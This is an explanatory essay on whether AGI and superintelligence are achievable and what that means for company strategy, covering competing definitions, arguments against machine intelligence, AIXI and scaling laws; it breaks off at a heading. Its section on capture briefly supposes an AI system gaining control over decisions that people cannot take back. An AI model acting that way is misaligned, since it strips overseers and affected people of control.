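# Whether AGI and superintelligence are achievable, and what the answer means for company strategy

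## What do AGI, superintelligence and capture mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most economically valuable intellectual work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts, and on stronger definitions large human organisations, across nearly all intellectual tasks. People have speculated about such machines since the field of AI began. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI company Google DeepMind, points out that many of the largest AI organisations now treat human-level AGI as a target for the next decade. Companies and investors are committing money because of that target, although they often mean different things by AGI.

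### Language models and agents

The debate centres on large language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Such a network is a long chain of arithmetic containing billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first phase of training, the network receives a passage of text and outputs a probability for every word (strictly, every word fragment) that might come next. The training program then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the word that did come next. The penalty is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The program nudges all the parameters in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this over trillions of words. Since the text includes textbooks, computer code and legal arguments,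 predicting it well takes a lot of what people would call knowledge.

A network with only this training may continue a question with three more questions. Developers therefore train it again, usually on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training program makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check such as running code against tests. If the model tries a maths problem sixteen times and gets it right three times, training strengthens whatever those three attempts had in common, including the reasoning written out before the answer. Reinforcement learning works most readily on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results someone can check easily and reliably.

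A model's parameters normally stop changing after release. The model can use anything in the current conversation, but a skill it learns there does not carry over to the next one unless someone stores notes for it or trains it again. Several disputes about AGI depend on this limit.

An AI agent is a system that takes actions over many steps to pursue a goal. Most current agents consist of a language model inside an ordinary program called a harness. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an instruction to run code. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next command. This repeats until the job is done or the budget runs out. The harness also determines how much of the earlier work stays available to the model, so a better harness can raise a test score a lot without any change to the model.

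### Competing definitions of AGI

The best-known definition of AGI is an economic one from the Charter that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, adopted in 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) use a slightly looser version in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, in which systems need only match people. They concede that the Charter's wording leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. The wording also leaves open whether physical work counts. If it does, a system that could replace every lawyer and programmer but no nurse or plumber might not qualify as AGI.

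*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a numerical threshold for "transformative AI" proposed by Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. An agent passes the "Economic Turing Test" for a job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann would say that transformative AI has arrived once AI can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

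A graded definition avoids the single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) rate systems on performance and generality in *Position*, the Google DeepMind paper behind the "Levels of AGI". Level 0 is no AI. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The comparison with skilled adults makes the middle levels harder to reach than they sound. A "Competent" translation system, for example, must match the median translator, and most people cannot translate. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, one of the framework's principles is to judge potential rather than deployment, so, unlike in Mann's test, a system could qualify before any employer had used it.

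The levels' weakness is that they classify generality only as "narrow" or "general". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead proposes five degrees of generality, based on how much of the range of human tasks an agent masters. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such criteria, presents the two scales side by side. The finer scale seems more useful for a system that excels at programming but fails at bookkeeping.

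*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, following Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 received all 10 points for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 for reasoning on new problems, 4 for working memory, and zero for storing long-term memories.

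The equal weights have odd consequences. The mathematics component runs from arithmetic to calculus, so proving famous open conjectures would not raise a model's score. A model that forgets each day's work can never score above 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that the score does not directly predict automation. An investor would therefore be wrong to read a score of 57% as "57% of the way to replacing workers".

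The most demanding definitions require AI to beat people at every task. Surveys of researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) defines as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The RAND report also uses the same term for a much lower bar from an older survey, machines that do most human professions as well as a typical person. It also lists "top-human-expert-dominating AI", meaning systems at least as good as the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, a standard that leaves almost no distinction between AGI and superintelligence.

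### One model, several verdicts

In September 2026 OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, posted, "AGI has arrived." Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote the psychometric definition, replied that Huang had offered no evidence and no definitions. The consultancy Forrester agreed with Huang's conclusion, though not his reasoning, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Forrester had published its criteria thirteen months earlier: self-learning, collaboration and tool-building. Astra clearly meets the tool-building criterion, since it wrote its own software libraries in the middle of unfamiliar games. It learned during a session, but its learning ended with the session. It could clarify a goal through conversation, though unreliably, and could not adapt to a colleague's preferences over months.

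Those observations are enough to try Astra against the other definitions.

| Definition | What it requires | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, first stage | Effective work in a specific domain under close supervision | Meets it, barely on two of three criteria |
| Morris and colleagues, "Emerging" | At least the level of an unskilled person, across many tasks | Meets it |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | The median skilled adult, across most tasks | Probably not yet |
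| OpenAI's Charter | High autonomy, and better than people at most valuable work | Undecided on the work, doubtful on autonomy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | No published score; the lack of lasting memory should keep it below 100% |
| Every task | Better and cheaper than people at everything | Fails |

The "probably not yet" is based on Genewein and colleagues, who equate AGI with the "Competent" level and judge current models superhuman in many respects but not general enough. Two of them, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, also helped write the original levels, so they presumably use the word as it was first meant. Forrester's "competent AGI" is easier to achieve, since it only has to work within a specific domain under close supervision. Such a system is useful, but "general" is a strange word for something limited to a specific domain.

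Even on a single test, a model's score can depend on its harness, the software around the model. Forrester reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, which gave the model better memory. Astra has nearly mastered the games only if OpenAI's harness counts as part of Astra. A customer who buys the whole product will count it, but someone asking how well the model itself learns has reason not to.

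### The case that AGI is already here

Huang has an obvious financial interest in declaring that AGI has arrived. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reported that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips, with 400,000 more to come. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* noted that this was the second time he had declared it that year. But people without that interest have reached the same conclusion, and their argument deserves a proper answer.

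In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues start from a common informal definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. They note that no individual can do all of them, and that we credit people with general intelligence on fairly thin evidence from conversation and problem-solving. They sort the evidence for machines into three tiers, which Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, the middle is olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any human makes. Language models had reached the lower two tiers by early 2026. It is harder to judge whether AI has reached the highest, but Genewein and colleagues list AI work from 2026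 that might qualify, including a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in the mathematics of fluid flow.

They also answer the usual objections. They point out that people have false memories, just as models make things up. They argue that learning slowly doesn't make models less intelligent, because a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed a single year. Nor does acting only on instructions, because an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it never started a conversation.

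Some of the philosophers who replied in the Daily Nous blog post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* were not persuaded. Tim Maudlin objected that a giant look-up table could in principle produce all the right answers without any intelligence, so what we know about how a machine works is legitimate evidence rather than prejudice. Will Conner argued that general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations. Daniel Story found a tension in the argument, which defines general intelligence by what humans can do but dismisses as human-centred bias the complaint that some of those tasks need a body.

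Maudlin's point matters a great deal to whether a machine has a mind, but much less to an employer, who would pay as much for correct answers from a look-up table as from anything else. Conner's point matters to both, because an employee who never notices what needs doing is worth less. Chen and colleagues expressly separate intelligence from profitability, reliability and speed, so they can be right about general intelligence even if AI is still some way from meeting OpenAI's economic threshold.

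Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI against five families of definition, and it passed only under the family that measures task performance. Under the economic family, the claim could not be judged without evidence that AI was replacing labour. A single author did all the scoring, and the evidence is from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are now dated. The broader warning has held up better: whoever sets the definition also determines when someone can announce success, and the timing can affect share prices, regulation and contractual rights.

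### Superintelligence: better than whom?

The simplest comparison is with the best individual. "Superhuman" in the levels of Morris and colleagues means better than any individual person. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building such systems, describes a scenario with many AIs, each well beyond the top human expert and running at 100 times human speed.

Genewein and colleagues compare AI with organisations instead. Their superintelligence reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly a whole research field or a large corporation, who work on one problem for ten years. It does so at virtually any task and perhaps ten times faster. The experts have only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the decade building a superintelligence to solve the problem, and nothing would ever count as superhuman. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's champion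 program for the board game Go, fails on either comparison because it only plays Go.

The two bars may be closer together than they look, because software can be copied perfectly. A company with one AI that beats the best chemist can run a million copies of it, and Genewein and colleagues count such a collective as a single superintelligence if it clears the higher bar. A million excellent chemists may not amount to an excellent chemical industry, though, because organisations also need coordination, laboratories and time for experiments. Even a system that cleared the higher bar would still face physical limits and limits on what any computer can work out.

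### Capability, deployment and social change

Sarma and colleagues separate three events that people tend to treat as one when they predict when AGI will arrive. First, the capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. Later, organisations deploy it in products and everyday work. Later still, society changes measurably, in productivity, jobs or national security. A researcher who expects "AGI by 2030" and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right, because the researcher is predicting when the capability will exist and the economist when it will change society.

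The gaps can be long. American factories began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, though trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a firm around one. Unlike electric motors, a sufficiently capable AI might also shorten the gaps by helping firms adopt it.

Asking forecasters which stage they mean clears up the disputes that arise only because they mean different stages, but some of the disagreement is real. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

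### Three kinds of capture

For company strategy, capture means that someone gains lasting control of most of the profits, production or decisions in a company, market or economy. Someone who controls most of the profits, for example, may not control the production or the decisions.

Value capture is the share of the value created by a technology that a given company keeps. Airlines have created enormous value but kept little of it, because competition passes most of it to passengers. The same could happen to an AI developer, even if everybody needs its product.

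A company dominates production when it, or the machines it runs, does most of the producing. It can do this without earning high profits. For example, an electric utility may supply an entire city while a regulator caps its return.

Control over decisions is a separate kind of capture. A founder with special voting shares can direct a company while owning a small part of it, and a government can direct an industry without owning any of it. One kind of capture may lead to another, since companies can use profits to buy factories and political influence, but each step needs its own evidence.

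A government, an individual or an AI system could also do the capturing, not only a company. In its Charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and in a later statement it names companies, governments and individuals as the possible holders of that power. The individuals might be a company's own leaders, acting against its shareholders or its board. An AI system could capture if people handed decisions over to it and then could not take them back. The company that built the system would then be among the losers.

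The kinds of capture also happen at different stages. A developer generally has to deploy AGI to paying customers before it can profit. The developer might gain control over decisions sooner, because it could keep a very capable system to itself, for legal or strategic reasons, and use it to plan, persuade or break into computers.

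## Is human-level or greater machine intelligence possible in principle?

The main reason to think a machine could have general intelligence is that a physical object, the human brain, already has it. Some critics reply that machines can never match the brain, and others that matching it would take more computing than is practical. If either group is right, a company can safely leave AGI out of its plans.

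### The argument from the brain

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The human brain is a physical system, and it has general intelligence.
2. A machine could reproduce whatever it is about the brain that makes it intelligent.
3. So a machine could have general intelligence.

The critics discussed below mostly accept the first premise and dispute the second. The boldest support for the second is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a conjecture by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one cannot perfectly simulate quantum systems. If the principle is true, a large enough computer could run a simulated brain, which would answer questions as the original would. Genewein and colleagues rely on a similar assumption, which they describe as widely accepted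 but not undisputed.

The second premise could be true even if the principle is false, since AGI does not require a copy of a brain. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) distinguishes simulation from emulation. A machine simulates a person's multiplication if it gets the same answers, and emulates it only if it also works through the same steps. A pocket calculator only simulates it. If AGI is defined by the work it can do, simulation is enough.

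The argument doesn't establish when human-level machine intelligence could be built or how much it would cost. Leonardo da Vinci could see from birds that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but the first aeroplane came four centuries later. The argument also doesn't favour any particular method, including language models.

### Are minds too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022. Saba (2022), in a review with the same title, called theirs perhaps the strongest argument ever made against AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, defend it against its critics. It runs roughly as follows:

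1. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
2. A computer can only carry out algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
3. Mathematics can model a complex system only partially and for limited purposes.
4. So no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

A "complex" system, in the technical sense used here, changes its own parts and patterns over time, as the weather and the stock market do. A mechanical watch does not, so it is only complicated. Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on complex systems being non-ergodic, which means that an average over many cases can't be used to predict what will happen to one case over time.

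In an example from Ole Peters, each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth over many players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% of their wealth a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, the average wealth has grown about 130-fold, while the typical player has lost more than 99% of their money.

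They argue that machine learning has a similar problem. Training makes a model's average error small on a sample of past data. A small error there reliably predicts future performance only if the future data come from the same distribution, and they argue that data from human behaviour never will.

Landgrebe and Smith also answer the argument from the brain. They accept that the mind is entirely physical, but they point out that the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is unproven. Applying it to a brain would also require the equations and the starting state for roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. Even an exact simulation would only reproduce one brain's path through one set of circumstances.

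Building AGI may not require measuring 10²⁶ particles, which does sound hopeless. In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, Simon (2023) distinguishes copying a particular thing from making another thing of the same kind. A model that fails to predict exactly where a given hurricane will make landfall may still reproduce how hurricanes generally behave. Likewise, an AGI has to be intelligent but does not have to be a copy of a particular person.

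Simon also questions how well people themselves cope with complex systems. Few people can reliably beat the stock market, and the best tools for dealing with hurricanes are imperfect computer models. If rough models are good enough for people, they may be good enough for a machine. Rapaport similarly argues that a self-driving car only needs to have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. Rapaport adds that Landgrebe and Smith have shown at most that the task is beyond current mathematics, not that it is beyond any future mathematics.

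The brain may be the biggest problem for Landgrebe and Smith's argument. They hold that it responds well to new situations without any preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. But evolution and experience shaped the brain through past events alone, in the same changing world. If learning from the past could never prepare a system for a changing future, brains would not work either. Evolution also produced the brain without a mathematical model of it.

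Landgrebe and Smith also predict that AI models will fail on anything absent from their training data. But in 2026, AI systems proved results that nobody had proved before, including the one on the forced Navier–Stokes problem. Those proofs cannot have been in the training data, so they count against the prediction. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that mathematics, unlike a business negotiation, has fixed rules. That is a reasonable worry about today's models, but it is far from proving that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

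### The argument from Gödel's theorem

An older argument, made by Lucas (1961) in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, comes from mathematical logic. It starts from the idea that any machine producing mathematical statements corresponds to a formal system, which is a set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a formula, G, for any such system that is consistent (it never proves a contradiction) and strong enough for simple arithmetic. G means in effect "This formula is unprovable in the system."

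G states that the system cannot prove G. If the system could prove G, it could also prove that G is provable, which contradicts G. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas concluded that a person can see that G is true even though the machine cannot prove it. He held that the same argument works against any machine, so no machine is equivalent to a human mind.

The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument, claiming that mathematical insight is not computable. He also proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics, possibly of a kind that no computer could simulate.

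The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains that the argument, if it worked, would refute the view that a machine could have all of a person's cognitive abilities. But it has met numerous objections. The most damaging is that a person can't assert G outright without knowing that the system is consistent. Gödel's proof shows that *if* the system is consistent, then G is true, and a machine can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. Nobody is likely to know that a program complicated enough to match a human mind is consistent. People also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so a program that matched them might well be inconsistent.

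An old retort to Lucas is the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it. Nobody would conclude from this that he was less intelligent than everyone else.

Even a sound version of the argument would matter little to a company. It would show that any given machine is unable to prove some mathematical truths, but employers don't hire people to prove those truths. If Penrose is right about the physics, AGI would be impossible on ordinary computers, but engineers might still build a machine that uses that physics, as the brain presumably does.

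### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a kind of computation, which would make AGI possible in principle. But they argue that no one could build it in practice by training a machine on data.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data. Dr. Ingenia can draw examples of situations paired with what people do in them, and may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves like a person slightly more often than chance would. Formally, Dr. Ingenia must have a reasonable probability of finding an algorithm A for which

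Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. If 2 out of 10 behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and A has to beat 20% by the margin ε(n). This is a very weak requirement, because the margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, though no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

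The proof that Dr. Ingenia will fail uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. In this problem, we are given samples of inputs with yes-or-no outputs. We are also guaranteed that either a short, efficient program predicts the outputs perfectly, or no short program predicts them noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect that no algorithm can do it in a reasonable time once the problem gets large.

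Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. Dr. Ingenia could run it on the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance and test the resulting program on fresh samples. If the program beat chance, a perfect program would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, one almost certainly would not. That would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so there is no fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy". In 2026 van Rooij repeated the claim in Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, saying that even astronomical resources would not get AI companies close to human-level cognition.

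But the proof uses no facts about people. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) shows that the same proof would imply that it is intractable to learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known test collection, or even to tell light pictures from dark ones. Neural networks learned to classify ImageNet photographs in 2012.

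Guerzhoy traces the mistake to an assumption about the data. The proof requires a method that can learn from *any* distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, including outputs scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. For example, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. A learning method with suitable built-in assumptions can exploit structure, as the image networks did. The theorem therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but it does not show that human behaviour is impossible to learn.

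Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard as the general case. For example, people can carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including cryptographic ones. Guerzhoy answers that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and easier still if they include the code. This does not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

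Children provide some evidence that human-level machine intelligence is possible. They learn to behave like the people around them from a few years of examples, with help from whatever evolution built in. Dr. Ingenia may use any method, including building in the same help. AGI also does not have to behave like a person. A program that does a company's accounts by a method no accountant would use could fail Dr. Ingenia's test, but the company could still use it for its accounts.

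### Does anything stop at the human level?

If a machine can reach the human level, it can probably go beyond it. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it did not evolve to do chemistry or contract law. Engineers can build machines without those constraints.

The best-developed theory of the upper limit is universal AI, which Marcus Hutter, one of Genewein's co-authors, built around an imaginary agent called AIXI. The agent takes actions one at a time and receives an observation and a numerical reward after each. It starts with only one assumption about its world, that some computer program could generate it. AIXI therefore treats every such program as a hypothesis and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight. It shifts weight towards the programs that predict its observations well. It then chooses the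 action with the highest expected total reward across all the weighted programs, taking its own later actions into account.

For example, suppose AIXI has observed 0101010101. A program that prints "01" forever is shorter than one that prints those ten digits and then only 1s, so AIXI assigns a higher probability to 0 as the next digit.

Shane Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a score for the intelligence of any agent π:

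Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum covers every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward agent π can expect there. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but the score is a weighted average, so another agent may beat AIXI in a particular environment.

No computer can run AIXI, because the calculation requires knowing what every program will output. Some programs run for ever without producing the next digit, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop. Programmers can write approximations that improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts of it for steady gains.

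AIXI shows that the human level has no special place on at least one reasonable scale of intelligence. The theory also does not require the world to be ergodic, which is relevant to Landgrebe and Smith's argument. AIXI can learn in a world whose statistics keep changing, provided that some program could generate that world. But the theory does not specify how much computing power a useful level of intelligence needs, and performance averaged over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to success in the actual one. Genewein and colleagues see some resemblance between AIXI's predictions and the training of large models on internet text. They think this gives some reason to expect current methods to achieve a lot, but call the arguments neither complete nor conclusive.

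### The advantages of digital minds

The more practical reason to expect machines to pass the human level is that software can do things brains can't. Language models can already take in several books in seconds and memorise large parts of the internet. Faster chips speed up a program's reasoning, and more chips let it follow many lines of reasoning at once. An operator can pause a program, save it, and move it to a better computer.

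The ability to copy programs matters most for a business. Training a surgeon or an engineer takes decades, and each additional one takes the same time and money to train. A developer that has trained a program can copy it exactly, including everything in its memory.

Copies can also pool what they learn. If a thousand copies of a model each handled a different lawsuit, the developer could train the next version on all thousand cases, and every copy of that version would benefit from all of them. A law firm cannot give each of its thousand lawyers the experience of all thousand cases. Pooling is limited because watching someone else act does not always teach a system how to act, and because today's models learn little that lasts after their release.

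Genewein and colleagues stress that these advantages grow with computing power, so the gap between people and machines should widen as computers improve. They also mention some disadvantages of digital machines, such as that analogue computation could in principle use less energy. Neil Lawrence argues that people form deep concepts because they can communicate so little at a time, and that machines without this limit may never need to form them. Training on human writing seems to give models many human concepts anyway, though it is unclear whether it gives them enough.

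### What would still limit a superintelligence?

The laws of physics would limit a superintelligence. A signal travelling at the speed of light needs about 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the Earth, which would slow down any mind spread across several continents. Erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite space with finite energy can hold only a limited amount of information.

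Some problems also become very hard to compute as they get larger. Finding the best possible set of delivery routes is a standard example, though a good set is much easier to find and is enough for most companies. Nobody knows exactly where these limits lie, but Gödel's and Turing's theorems are permanent and would apply to a superintelligence as much as to any other program.

Chaotic systems limit prediction in a different way. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, then measurements ten times as accurate extend the forecast by less than a week. A more intelligent forecaster could use the measurements better but would still need them. Landgrebe and Smith have a good point about this limit, although it applies to people as well as machines.

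Experiments may be the limit that companies notice first. When a simulation is not accurate enough, someone has to run the experiment in the real world, and cells, patients and economies do not speed up because the researcher thinks faster. A drug company with a superintelligence might design a better drug in an afternoon but still have to wait ten years to find out whether it improved ten-year survival. Better theory could reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody can say by how much. For this reason, Genewein and colleagues say that the known limits do not settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a specific goal, such as curing ageing.

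## Can more computing power and data get from today's systems to AGI?

Even if human-level machine intelligence is possible, developers may not yet know how to build it. Many are betting on scaling, which means improving AI by using more computing power ("compute") and data with broadly the same methods. The bet became popular because researchers found that, before training a language model, they could estimate how well it would predict text.

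### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

L is the loss, the average penalty −log p on each token (a word or fragment of a word) of text that the model has not seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with infinite training text, since nobody can always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite training text. A and B set the size of those terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34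 and β = 0.28.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, the loss is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086, or about 1.81. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this improvement takes 100 times the compute. Another hundredfold increase would lower the loss only to about 1.75.

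The formula's constants are less certain than its general shape. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted it to the same experiments in 2024 and put E at about 1.82, which would make a loss of 1.81 impossible. With their constants, the hundredfold increase would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to 1.89.

### From loss to abilities

Knowing what a model's loss will be is not enough to predict what the model will be able to do. The loss is an average over all kinds of tokens, and many of them, such as closing brackets, have little to do with whether a model can design a drug. An ability may also depend on getting many steps right in a row. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right 90% of the time completes the whole proof 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. Small, smooth improvements at each step can therefore look like a new skill appearing suddenly.

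OpenAI's own figures are a good example. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from training a better predictor. Pachocki also published the loss of OpenAI's models on a private sample of code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the loss as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. (The sample is different from DeepMind's, so these numbers are not comparable with Chinchilla's.)

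A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of 37%, taking a geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means 47%. Someone who knew in 2022 only that 37% would become 47% probably could not have predicted the mathematics. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but the curve does not show which ones.

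### Four ways to spend the compute

People use "scaling" for at least four things: pre-training (the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text), reinforcement learning, letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it, and running many agents at once. The Chinchilla law covers only pre-training.

OpenAI's pre-training seems to have stalled and then restarted. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the data as proof that pre-training still works, but would also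 like to see the loss plotted against compute. OpenAI plotted the loss against dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods.

The speed-up may also have a more ordinary explanation. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of research all at once. That would fit the flat stretch before the drop, and would make the 2026 rate a poor guide to 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text is small.

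Reinforcement learning can improve a model a great deal without changing its pre-training loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities (Lorica, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137 (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly identical losses and scored 130, 133 and 140. The tests were run under different settings, so small gaps in score mean little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large.

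It is less clear how long these gains will continue. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the best score on Epoch AI's own index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company had a second doubling. If large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speedups, it sped up each company's progress once and has not kept accelerating it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025), a study that used over 400,000 chip-hours, found that performance followed an S-shaped curve as compute increased, with a ceiling that depended on the training recipe.

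A model uses more compute per answer when it reasons for longer. OpenAI reported in 2024 that each doubling of this compute raised the accuracy of o1, its first reasoning model, by roughly the same number of points on a mathematics competition. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens. That might explain why the prediction error (loss) of OpenAI's models broke from its trend in 2026 when broader measures of ability did not.

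Many agents can make many attempts at the same problem. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of at least one success. This only helps if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. On the same competition, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a trained scorer chose among 1,000.

Agents can also divide up a job. Kim and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). Teams with a central coordinator did 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the parts can be done separately. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. A million copies of a model may therefore be little help with a job whose steps must be done in order.

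### Effective compute

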